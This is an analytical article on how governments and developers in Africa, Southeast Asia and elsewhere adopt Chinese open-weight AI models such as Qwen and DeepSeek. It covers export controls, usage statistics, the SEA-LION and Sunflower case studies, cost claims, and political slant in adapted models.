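# How Global South governments and developers are adopting or resisting Chinese open-weight AI models

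## What open-weight models are, and what China offers with them

Chinese open-weight AI models are AI systems, mostly language models, that Chinese companies train and publish for anyone to download, modify and run. The main families are Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and the models of DeepSeek and MiniMax. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leading American companies, keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. Governments and developers in the Global South (loosely, the poorer and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) can therefore rent an American model, build on a Chinese one or train their own, and many do some of each.

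China's strong position is recent. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, many Chinese labs began by building on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Then in January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. The chip company Nvidia then had the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Even Baidu, a large Chinese technology company that had kept its models closed, has since published some of them.

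### What "open" covers

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The maker of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. If the maker keeps them private, the model is closed, and users can reach it only through the maker's app or a paid connection. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reserves "open-source" for a model whose maker also releases the code and the training data.

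Few developers release their training data along with a model's weights. Stanford HAI describes openness as a gradient, with a variety of licences along it, and considers the release of both data and training code uncommon. People often assume that open-weight models come with their training data, and the usual terminology adds to the confusion. In a June 2026 report from Southeast Asia, The Wire China noted that the common term in China is *kai yuan*, "open source", even for models whose developers keep their training data to themselves.

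A government ministry that downloads Qwen can test it, alter it and keep it permanently. But because Alibaba has not released the training data, the ministry cannot look up which books or news archives the model learned from, see what Alibaba filtered out, or rebuild the model from scratch.

Most buyers could not afford to rebuild a model anyway. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, puts the cost of training a leading open-weight model at around $200 million. Most developers instead adapt an existing model, called a base model. They can do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, such as several thousand questions about tax law with good answers. If the base model performs poorly in the target language, they may first need continued pre-training, which is further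 training on large amounts of raw text in that language. A published model made in either way is a derivative of the base model. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, has fine-tuned models from Alibaba, Google and Meta to improve how they handle Southeast Asian languages and cultures.

Governments disagree about whether an adapted foreign model counts as "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a state can run and control itself. Some think this requires a model trained at home, while others accept a foreign base model run on domestic machines. Foong Chee Mun, head of the Malaysian company YTL AI Labs, told The Wire China that governments like his see open source as "something that you can control". His company trained its Ilmu model family on American chips and drew on research published by Chinese labs.

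### Three ways to use a Chinese model

How much control users have depends more on where a model runs than on which model it is. People can use the same DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own app, through an API (which lets a program send requests to a model on someone else's servers), or by downloading a copy.

| Way of using the model | Who sees the data | Who can cut off access | Who pays for what |
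|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's app or website | The maker | The maker, or a government with power over it | The maker bears the computing cost; users pay nothing or a subscription |
| The maker's API | The maker | The maker, or a government with power over it | The customer pays for each token, a fragment of text that serves as the billing unit |
| A downloaded copy on one's own or a local company's machines | Whoever runs the machines | The local operator; the maker has no switch | Usually no fee for the model; the user pays for chips, electricity and staff, or rents them |

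A model's weights are a file, and only the software around them can send data anywhere. A bank or ministry that runs a copy on computers cut off from outside networks can therefore keep its documents from the model's Chinese developer.

A free licence for the largest open-weight models is of little use to an organisation that cannot afford the hardware to run them. DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 1,600 gigabytes, several times the memory of any single AI chip, so running even one copy requires a rack of expensive equipment. Smaller models need much less.

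Many users therefore rent, often from the company that made the model. Alteredverse, a Singapore start-up that builds virtual worlds, runs Qwen on its own servers while it tests products and may move them to Alibaba's cloud when it releases them. It would then pay Alibaba for the computing but not for the model. The company's chief executive estimates that using Alibaba's servers has cut its costs by 70 to 80 percent. This arrangement would fall between the second and third rows of the table, because Alibaba would run the machines and could end the contract, but the start-up could take the same weights to another host.

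Free models also earn money through cloud computing. Kotasthane and colleagues cite Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, as saying that open models drive demand for computing, and they attribute much of the 34 percent growth in Alibaba's cloud revenue in the September 2025 quarter to developers who build on free Qwen models. In Southeast Asia, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent already report 37 cloud "availability zones" (separate data-centre sites), compared with 30 for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, though not all of the Chinese zones can run AI.

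### What Beijing has promised and what has arrived

The Chinese government presents open models as development aid. In July 2026, Xi Jinping attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for the first time. There he pledged support for open-source models, described AI as an "international public good" and launched the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the organization has its headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. Lim and Wen write that many analysts see it as a rival to Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on chips, AI and critical minerals.

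Asia Society describes the organization as an infrastructure and capacity-building initiative that runs alongside the United Nations' AI process, which sounds more like a development agency than a regulator. Kotasthane and colleagues report that Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. If the 29 signatories took all of them, each would get about 170. That could help a small civil service, but it would not ease the shortage of chips. Member governments also can't tell from the pledge what money they can draw on or what the organization can require in return.

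Xi made a second proposal in September, at the summit of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. He proposed creating an open-source AI community for cooperation on language models, applications and technical training, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South*, an article from a Chinese business school.

The models themselves have clearly arrived, in large numbers and at little or no charge. Some money has also arrived, most visibly 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) from the Guangxi provincial government for a joint AI centre in Malaysia.

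Companies also make smaller offers directly. Alibaba representatives approached Damar Juniarto, an Indonesian researcher and former lecturer, through a professional society and offered him free Qwen training and tokens. The offer was open only to university staff and researchers. Juniarto told The Wire China that none of the students he had worked with at ten Indonesian universities used Qwen or DeepSeek daily, and that they mostly used ChatGPT for fairly simple tasks. This is one person's observation, and it is a poor test of whether such offers work because students weren't eligible. Alibaba's restriction makes sense if it aims to reach the people who teach and build rather than to win users quickly. An unnamed representative of another large Chinese technology company was more pessimistic about his own firm's AI projects in Indonesia, comparing them to "dropping an ice cube in a hotpot".

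### How secure the Chinese supply is

A company cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. The risk for anyone building on Chinese models is that the next version will be closed or come with conditions.

Alibaba has already started withholding the weights of its newest models. By June 2026 its latest Qwen models were available only by subscription, and in November it launched its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, without the weights. Business Standard's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (2026), a Bloomberg report, reports that decision alongside Beijing's plans to restrict AI that could aid cyberattacks. But Alibaba was withholding weights months before those plans became public, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. There is also a commercial motive. In a 2024 interview that Kotasthane and colleagues quote, Moonshot's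 founder, Yang Zhilin, said that a company with a leading model would very likely be irrational to give it away, and that openness suits laggards. Moonshot later published its own models, and Yang then described openness as partly a way to find customers. If his 2024 view was right, Chinese companies may become less open as their models improve.

MiniMax still publishes weights, but the licence for its latest model as of June entitles the company to a share of the money made from especially profitable uses. This may never affect a school or a ministry, but a start-up that builds a successful product on the model could have to pay. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still releasing their models openly in June, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

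On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft would ban the export of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data" or above certain thresholds of scale or ability. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster for the thresholds: more than 10^26 operations of training computation, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten. The draft names no models, but *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the parameter limit. DeepSeek V4 is below that limit but could still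 be restricted for its capability.

For users abroad, the exemptions matter more than the thresholds. The Commerce Ministry set them out in a statement that 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua:

- Technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers falls outside the controls.
- New open-source releases qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry says will come almost as soon as a company files.
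- Access to a restricted model through an API, app or website does not count as a technology export.
- Installing a restricted model locally in another country does count, though a Chinese company that uses its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence.
- Exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization will receive extra "convenience and support", so membership may carry a practical benefit.

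The draft is a little perverse from a buyer's point of view because it leaves alone the forms of access that keep foreign users dependent on a Chinese company's servers, but covers the private installation that a security-conscious ministry might prefer. Published weights remain the safest thing to build on, though they would still need a licence, and Beijing could stop granting it automatically. A Straits Times opinion column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), similarly argues that Beijing is not cutting off access now but is making clear that it can.

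So far the system appears to allow releases. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies, including those already under way, since 16 October, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Within a week, the same state-linked account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained rights to release openly and license overseas. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' requests for comment. The public comment period closed on 15 November, and two days later Business Standard still described the rules as a draft.

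The labs seem to have expected less restriction. At the Shanghai conference in July, their leaders told Asia Society that they felt no government pressure to close their models. That same month, Reuters reported that officials had discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Outside analysts also misjudged the timing. In August, Kotasthane and colleagues predicted that Chinese restrictions would begin around late 2028, but the draft appeared ten weeks later.

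### How secure the American supply is

The supply of American models has already failed once. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to block foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and said it had to disable both. Its other models kept working, but any foreign business that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model without warning. TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026), published four days later amid alarm in India, concluded that access through an API is not strategic control. The article shows how fast access disappeared, but it appeared too early to report when or how the order ended. The length of the gap matters because losing access for several months would be a reason to change suppliers, whereas losing it for a few days would be an outage.

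More restrictions may follow. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend American export controls to technology that foreigners use over the internet or through cloud services. As of mid-June the Senate had not passed it.

An order like the one in June works because a closed model runs on its maker's servers. A similar order from Beijing would work equally well against DeepSeek's API. Neither government can disable a copy of an open-weight model, American or Chinese, that a user already holds. But when The Wire China compared the two countries' open-weight models in June, the American ones were much smaller. Google's Gemma 4 had 31 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of DeepSeek V4's total. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to ability, but a developer who wanted a very large model that no foreign company could switch off had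 mainly Chinese ones to choose from at the time.

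## What usage figures show

Most figures on the spread of Chinese models come from three companies, which measure different things. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open-weight models and counts how often people and programs download them. OpenRouter sends requests from developers' programs to many companies' models and counts the tokens processed. Microsoft estimates the share of each country's population that uses AI websites and apps.

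### Downloads

In the first seven months of 2026, Hugging Face recorded 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models, compared with 418 million of Google's and 227 million of Meta's, according to eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*. Alibaba gave a higher figure, saying its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months (Fortune, 2026). At least part of the gap is because Alibaba counts downloads from several platforms, while Hugging Face counts only its own.

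The American share of Hugging Face downloads fell from 60 percent around 2022 to 16 percent in November 2025, according to The Wire China. In its spring report on open models, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share over the past year at 41 percent. Much of the rest goes to models from individuals and loose groups with no clear home country.

The very large models that Chinese labs are known for make up little of this traffic. Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion for 1 percent, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report. One small model from outside the Qwen family, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, about three-quarters as many as all Qwen models together. It turns text into numbers so that software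 can search it. None of the 25 most downloaded models came out in 2026, and 13 date from 2022.

Many of these downloads are automated, which Hugging Face's spring report notes inflates the counts for small models. A company whose testing software fetches a fresh copy of Qwen every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a ministry that downloads Qwen once and installs it on 500 computers adds one. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* points out that the count also leaves out anyone who uses the model through an API.

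Downloads in GGUF, a file format for running models on one's own machine, are a better guide to local use than total downloads. 华尔街见闻 reports about 39.6 million GGUF downloads a month for Qwen, nearly twice as many as for Google's Gemma and more than five times as many as for Meta's Llama. Qwen's lead over Google is much larger in total downloads, where it is fivefold.

None of these figures show where the users are. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), the largest study of the download logs, covers 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025 and records the country of each model's developer. A Qwen download counts as Chinese whether it happens in Lagos or Hangzhou. The figures that 华尔街见闻 gives from the summer report also sort models by maker and size. Hugging Face's spring report says that people typically use models most in the regions where they were developed, but its text gives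 no numbers for Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America or India. If the pattern holds for Qwen, a large part of its 2 billion downloads may come from China.

### Derivatives

Making a derivative usually takes more effort than downloading a model, so derivatives are better evidence that people are building on it. Constellation Research quotes the summer report's count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, and 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) reports that the Qwen total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, which is roughly what the earlier pace would produce.

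The number of Qwen derivatives depends heavily on the definition. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 by one method and over 200,000 when it included every model whose publisher had tagged it "Qwen". Alibaba claims more than 300,000.

Even the narrower count includes different kinds of work. A derivative may be a model that a team spent months teaching a new language, or a copy compressed to fit a smaller computer. The third-largest source in the summer report is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed copies and versions ready for fine-tuning, many of them from Qwen. Most derivatives probably have few users, since 85.6 percent of all models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 total downloads.

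According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that American companies released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some developers had fine-tuned the Chinese model, while others had only compressed it, converted its format or fitted it to particular chips.

The worldwide count of Qwen derivatives is weak evidence about any one region, because the total would be the same if every derivative came from California or Shenzhen. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Munga (2026) writes that developers are moving from closed American models to Chinese open-weight ones, "especially in Africa and the Global South", and cites the 150,000 Qwen derivatives as a sign of "staggering uptake". Munga also cites individual African projects, and may well be right about Africa.

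### Traffic through OpenRouter

Chinese open models grew from 1.2 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent, according to a study of 100 trillion tokens that TechBriefly (2025) covered in December 2025. By August 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, they had a clear lead in tokens on the service, though it gives no percentage.

TechBriefly wrongly calls the 30 percent a share of "global AI usage". It is a share of the traffic through one service, which attracts developers who want to compare models and switch between them easily. These developers are probably quicker than most customers to move to a cheaper model. The data leaves out banks that contract directly with OpenAI, students who use the free ChatGPT app, and ministries that run their own copies of Qwen.

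Counting tokens also gives heavy users more weight. One programming agent that uses 10 million tokens counts as much as 10,000 people who each use 1,000 tokens on a question. The figures are good evidence that many developers who pay by the token find Chinese models worth using, but a worldwide share can't show whether this is true of developers in Kenya or Brazil.

### Microsoft's estimates by country

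Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), which includes figures for individual countries, estimated that use of DeepSeek in Africa in late 2025 was two to four times that in other regions. It attributed the higher use to DeepSeek's free chatbot, which requires no credit card, and to promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei through partnerships and telecom services.

*Measuring AI Diffusion*, by Misra, Wang and colleagues, explains how Microsoft estimates the share of people who use AI at all. Microsoft looks for visits to a list of AI sites and apps in usage data from Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share it, then scales the result up to cover people who use other computers or phones.

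The estimate depends heavily on the scaling, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 20 percent of a country's Windows users use AI, that Microsoft estimates that 10 percent of working-age people have access to a computer or tablet, and that phones carry three times as much web traffic as computers. The estimate for computers is then 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent of working-age people, and the estimate for phones is three times that, or 6 percent. Microsoft adds the two and subtracts 0.12 percentage points (2 percent of 6 percent) for people who use both, which gives about 7.9 percent. About three-quarters of that total comes from phones, which the Windows data do not cover.

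This is a serious weakness in countries where most people go online by phone. The method assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide their other web use, which Misra and colleagues concede is hard to validate. They also set computer access at no less than 10 percent in even the poorest countries, because their estimates there would otherwise look unrealistically low. Where fewer people have a computer, this minimum raises the estimate.

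The data for some countries are too limited for a separate estimate. Microsoft's tables list the same figure, 6.8 percent, for Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda in late 2025, so the figure for Uganda is an East African average.

The share of a country's population that uses DeepSeek depends on how many people use AI at all. If Microsoft's "market share" means the share of AI users who use DeepSeek, multiplying it by the share of working-age people who use AI gives the share of working-age people who use DeepSeek. Microsoft doesn't define the term, and this calculation would not work if it meant a share of visits. Microsoft gives a percentage for Cuba but shows DeepSeek's share in African countries only as colour bands on a map, so the table below uses Cuba's published share and two assumed shares for Uganda.

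| Country, late 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | DeepSeek's share of AI users | Working-age people who use DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 6.1% | 49% (published) | 3.0% |
| Uganda | 6.8% | 10% (assumed) | 0.7% |
| Uganda | 6.8% | 25% (assumed) | 1.7% |

Even a large market share amounts to few people in a country where AI use is low. About 6.8 percent of working-age people in Uganda use AI, so if DeepSeek had a quarter of those users, about one working-age person in 60 would use it. In Cuba, where DeepSeek's share is 49 percent, many of its users may have had few alternatives. Microsoft notes that in the places where DeepSeek is strongest, American services face restrictions or foreign technology is hard to get.

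Microsoft's next report, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), raises the figure for Uganda and its neighbours to 7.6 percent but contains no DeepSeek figures, so it provides no newer DeepSeek share for this calculation.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in the subject. It makes Copilot, one of the products it measures, and Munga recounts that its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in 2025 that America must win the race to have the world adopt American technology. News of a Chinese rival's rise in Africa supports his argument. The estimate may still be right, and Microsoft has published its method and its national figures for overall AI use, but outsiders can't check the underlying Windows data.

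The larger problem is that Microsoft measures visits to DeepSeek's website and app, which don't show who builds on Chinese models. The data would include a Ugandan student who chats with DeepSeek but miss a Ugandan start-up that runs DeepSeek's weights inside its own product. Microsoft names DeepSeek's open licence as one reason for its rise, but a free chatbot running a closed model would produce the same visits.

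### What people in Indonesia and Singapore report

The Wire China's interviews in Southeast Asia suggest more modest use than the download counts do. None of Damar Juniarto's students at ten Indonesian universities used Qwen or DeepSeek daily. Indonesian businesses also seem to have little interest so far. Paratekno, which sells Huawei's cloud services there, has signed up 60 to 80 clients, but only ten have expressed interest in using AI models. Most of these clients probably don't yet see a use for AI of any kind. Distrust of Chinese technology is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since they already buy from a Chinese supplier.

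Christian Guntur Lebang, of the Jakarta think tank Lab45, estimates that fewer than 10 percent of Indonesian technology companies use AI. He also says that Indonesian developers consider Anthropic's Claude the better model but "will always pick the cheapest one". If both claims are true, Chinese models would be popular within a very small group. That would fit Juniarto's account, since students who want help with simple tasks can use ChatGPT for free and have no reason to compare API prices.

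Singapore is much richer than Indonesia and uses AI far more. Microsoft estimated that 60.9 percent of working-age people in Singapore used AI in late 2025, compared with 12.7 percent in Indonesia. Alvin Yap, the chief executive of Alteredverse, guesses that about half of Singapore's AI developers are testing both Chinese and Western models and the other half use only Western ones, which would mean that hardly anyone relies on Chinese models alone. Yap's company uses Qwen, so he may know more developers who use Chinese models than a random sample would include. Developers who test a model also may not use it in a product. A useful survey would ask a representative sample of developers which base model their current product uses and whose machines it runs on.

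Sales figures avoid some of these problems, because a customer has at least decided to pay. The Wire China reported that Z.ai earned more in Southeast Asia in the first half of 2025 than in any other region outside China. The article doesn't give the amount, which could still be small because Z.ai sells mostly in China.

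## What developers found when they compared models

Two projects, SEA-LION in Singapore and Sunflower in Uganda, have built on both Chinese and American models and published test scores. Both projects had sensible reasons to use Qwen, but the Qwen models they chose had no clear initial lead in the local languages.

### Singapore's SEA-LION

SEA-LION is a family of models that AI Singapore adapts to Southeast Asian languages. For version 3, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (*SEA-LION*, 2025) trained two American base models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion), on the same data. They first continued pre-training each model on 200 billion tokens, 55 percent in Southeast Asian languages, 25 percent in English and 20 percent in computer code. The English helped keep the models from losing abilities they already had. The team then fine-tuned both models on about 17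 million instructions with answers.

On SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's benchmark for the region's languages, Gemma's average rose from 55.3 to 69.4 and Llama's from 41.5 to 61.8. The training cut Gemma's lead from 13.9 points to 7.5, but the choice of base model still mattered a good deal. The comparison isn't perfectly even because the team later merged each model with others from its own family, but the gap was already 7.2 points before merging.

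Ng and colleagues tested an unmodified Qwen 2.5 of similar size but didn't train any Chinese model. Qwen scored 44.6 and was especially bad at Tamil, with 21 points to Gemma's 52. Tamil is an official language of Singapore, so that gap alone was a reason to prefer Gemma. Qwen might still have done well with the same training, since Llama started below Qwen and, after training, scored far above the untrained Qwen.

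AI Singapore made version 4 from several base models. The Gemma 3 version came first, in August 2025, with 500 billion tokens of continued pre-training, according to *Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B* (2025), a hosting company's page. A version based on Qwen3-32B followed in November. Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model* reports that its training included over 100 billion tokens of regional text. The scores below come from *gemma4 SEA*, a developer's project that includes an undated copy of the SEA-HELM leaderboard.

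| Base model | SEA-LION version | Unmodified | After AI Singapore's training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 32.97 | 43.47 | 10.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 44.62 | 49.86 | 5.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 | 59.74 | 59.84 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 58.60 | 60.82 | 2.22 |

The version 3 models score lower here than in Ng and colleagues' paper, probably because the leaderboard covers more languages and tasks.

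The two version 4 models finished one point apart, which is too little to base a decision on without a margin of error. The Qwen version gained more, but the two had different amounts of training, so this can't show that Qwen learns the region's languages more easily.

Both gained much less than the version 3 models. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* suggests this is because Gemma 3 had probably already been trained on the good public text in the larger languages, and the team got better results from text that was new to the model. An average can also hide gains in particular languages. Even so, Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 Next scored 60.73 without any local training, almost level with the best SEA-LION. A developer who has enough hardware and only needs good average performance might do as well to wait for the next free release.

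AI Singapore dropped one American model family, Meta's Llama, from version 4 of SEA-LION, kept another, Gemma, and added a Chinese one, Alibaba's Qwen. TechNode reported the November release as a move from Meta's models to Alibaba's, but *SEA-LION v4*, AI Singapore's list of the models in that version, includes several Gemma models alongside the Qwen ones, and another based on Apertus, a Swiss model. The list shows about 1,300 downloads each for the largest Qwen and Gemma versions.

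The government did not present the release as a change of sides either. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM* (2025) announced the Qwen version on 24 November. Four days later, a Singapore minister praised the project without naming any base model (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). AI Singapore also had practical reasons to work with both suppliers, since Google's engineers had helped speed up training for the Gemma version and Alibaba gave technical support for the Qwen one.

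Version 4.5, from May 2026, again used both families. According to Montalan (2026), a member of the team, its base models were Qwen 3.6, with 27 billion parameters, and the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* says the team trained the Qwen version by distillation, teaching it to imitate the output probabilities of a larger Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Developers can get all of these probabilities from a model whose weights they hold, whereas the makers of closed models usually reveal few or none. Very large open-weight models are therefore useful even to a team that plans to release a small one.

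Test scores alone would not have decided which model to use for version 4.5. *gemma4 SEA* compared unmodified models on knowledge questions in six Southeast Asian languages. Gemma 4 31B averaged 82.4, and Qwen 3.5 27B averaged 79.4. Gemma's largest lead was in Burmese, while Qwen was very slightly ahead in Indonesian and Vietnamese.

"Chinese" and "American" are also rather loose labels for these models. AI Singapore used a Gemma model and a Qwen model to write 5 million of the training examples for SEA-LION version 3, so even the Llama-based SEA-LION learned partly from a Chinese model's output.

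### Uganda's Sunflower

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, released its Sunflower model in two sizes in October 2025, both adapted from Qwen 3. The model's developer Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google researcher, first tested Chinese and American models and found Qwen better at Ugandan languages, cheaper and easier to adapt, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026). allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a report by Radio France Internationale, also says the developers had tried tools from Meta and Google and that Qwen understood better.

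The makers' own paper only partly supports this. For *Sunflower*, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) had professional translators put 100 English sentences into each of 31 Ugandan languages, then tested models in both directions. One of their two main measures, BLEU, counts the words and phrases that a model's translation shares with the human one. The other, chrF, counts shared sequences of characters, which suits languages that build long words out of many parts.

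| Model | chrF (0 to 1) | BLEU (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower-32B | 0.400 | 14.38 |
| Qwen3-32B, unmodified | 0.192 | 2.85 |
| Gemma 3 27B, unmodified | 0.227 | 1.79 |

Before training, Gemma was ahead on one measure and Qwen on the other. Gemma's character error rate was also far higher, at 3.2 against about 1 for Qwen. A rate of 3.2 means that correcting the output would take more than three times as many edits as the right answer has characters, which suggests that Gemma's output was often much too long. Someone reading the translations could reasonably have preferred Qwen. But on multiple-choice questions in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, unmodified Qwen3-32B scored 28 percent, only three points above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. Gemma 2, with less than a third as many parameters, scored 38 percent.

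Sunbird's local data made a much larger difference than the choice between these two base models. The team scanned out-of-print books, aligned Bible translations in 28 languages and transcribed over 500 hours of talk radio. After cleaning, this came to only about 750 million characters, but it roughly doubled Qwen's chrF score. Sunflower-32B beat the best closed model in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 0.435 to 0.408 when translating into English and by 0.357 to 0.301 when translating from English. Newer closed models may have caught up. On the multiple-choice questions, Sunflower scored 42 percent, still far behind GPT-4o's 65 percent.

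The main training run for the 32-billion-parameter model took about eight hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $256 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. That excludes failed runs, fine-tuning, staff and, above all, collecting the data. But a team with its own data can move to a different base model fairly cheaply.

Sunbird has used Google's models for some of its newer work. Munga, citing a June report in Foreign Policy, calls this a switch and gives the developer's reasons: the smaller Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3, need less computing power to run, fit on phones and can handle speech as well as text. Speech support matters where many people can't read well.

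Sunbird AI has not switched entirely from Qwen to Gemma, as it also published a preview of a new Qwen model in 2026. Its new Qwen and Gemma models both translate dozens of African languages, and Sunbird scored them on the same test set. *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B* has a chrF score of 0.565 for Luganda, and its published scores average 0.42 across all 69 languages tested. *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B* scores 0.474 for Luganda and averages 0.34 across all the languages.

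The comparison shows what Sunbird gives up for portability, but it is not a fair test of Alibaba against Google because the Qwen model is nearly twice the size. The compressed Qwen version is about an 8-gigabyte download, too big for most cheap phones. Hugging Face lists the Gemma version at 5 billion parameters, which would take about 2.5 gigabytes at the same four bits per parameter. The Gemma version's speech recognition is still poor in many languages, getting about 16 percent of words wrong in Swahili but 50 percent in Luganda.

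Another African developer, Crane AI Labs, also wanted a model that runs offline. It based its Swahili model on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 because Gemma is small and uses little memory, according to Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*.

### What start-ups say they save

The largest claimed saving comes from Kenya. Sentai Simons used a Chinese model to build JibuDocs, a tool that turns paper legal records into searchable databases, and tailored it with about 1 million legal files, Xinhua reports. He put development and maintenance at roughly $25,000 and said a commercial service such as Anthropic's Claude would have cost more than $1 million. This is a founder's estimate, given to Chinese state media without a breakdown.

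Whether the larger sum is realistic depends on how long the files are and what the model had to do with them, and Xinhua explains neither. If each file had ten pages of 700 tokens, transcribing them all would mean reading 7 billion tokens and writing as many. At assumed closed-model prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, that would cost $126,000, with $21,000 for reading and $105,000 for writing. To pass $1 million, the files would have to average about 80 pages, or the estimate would have to include repeated processing or years of customers' searches. Any of these is possible with court records.

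The smaller sum looks tight. Renting a single AI chip for a year at an assumed $2 an hour costs about $17,500, which leaves $7,500 for scanning, storage, software and wages. Simons could have managed on that if he did most of the work unpaid and someone else had already scanned the files, or if he needed the chip for only a few weeks.

Even if both sums are right, they compare an open-weight model with a closed one. Simons could also have avoided Claude's fees by using Gemma, and Xinhua doesn't report whether he tried it. His claim is a decent argument for free models, but not for Chinese ones in particular.

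Other companies mix suppliers according to the task. Curacel, a Nigerian company that processes insurance claims, uses both Western models and Z.ai's GLM models. It told Xinhua that GLM gave comparable results at lower cost on high-volume work such as data extraction and customer support. The Wire China reports that engineers at Alteredverse in Singapore prefer Claude for writing software but use Qwen for characters in virtual worlds, because they find it gives the characters more personality than Meta's open models do.

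Tze Jin Shee, a machine-learning specialist at the Malaysian consultancy Entermind AI, told The Wire China that his firm favors Chinese models because it wants the biggest model available and Western developers offer no open-weight equivalent. Size matters less for applications such as a Swahili translator that runs on a phone.

### Political slant

A developer who adapts a Chinese model may also inherit its maker's political line. Alex Colville of the China Media Project asked Sunflower questions in Luganda about China and Uganda, each three times. Its answers on Taiwan's history and international politics were balanced, but on other subjects they followed Beijing's line. Sunflower described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics, avoided criticizing China's human rights record and firmly denied that Xi Jinping is a dictator. When asked about competition from Chinese businesses,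 it gave two wholly positive answers and one that mentioned the pressure on Ugandan firms.

Sunflower was also soft on Uganda's politicians. Ugandan members of parliament can set their own salaries, which are among the highest in the world. Alibaba's Qwen models readily mention the public anger about this, but Sunflower answered that the pay reflected hard work and attracted talent. The original model didn't give this answer, so it can't simply be a Chinese slant that survived adaptation. It may come from the Ugandan text that Sunbird added, or Sunflower may have made up a plausible reason. Akera and colleagues found that its recall of facts was mixed and that it would try to answer questions even about things that don't exist.

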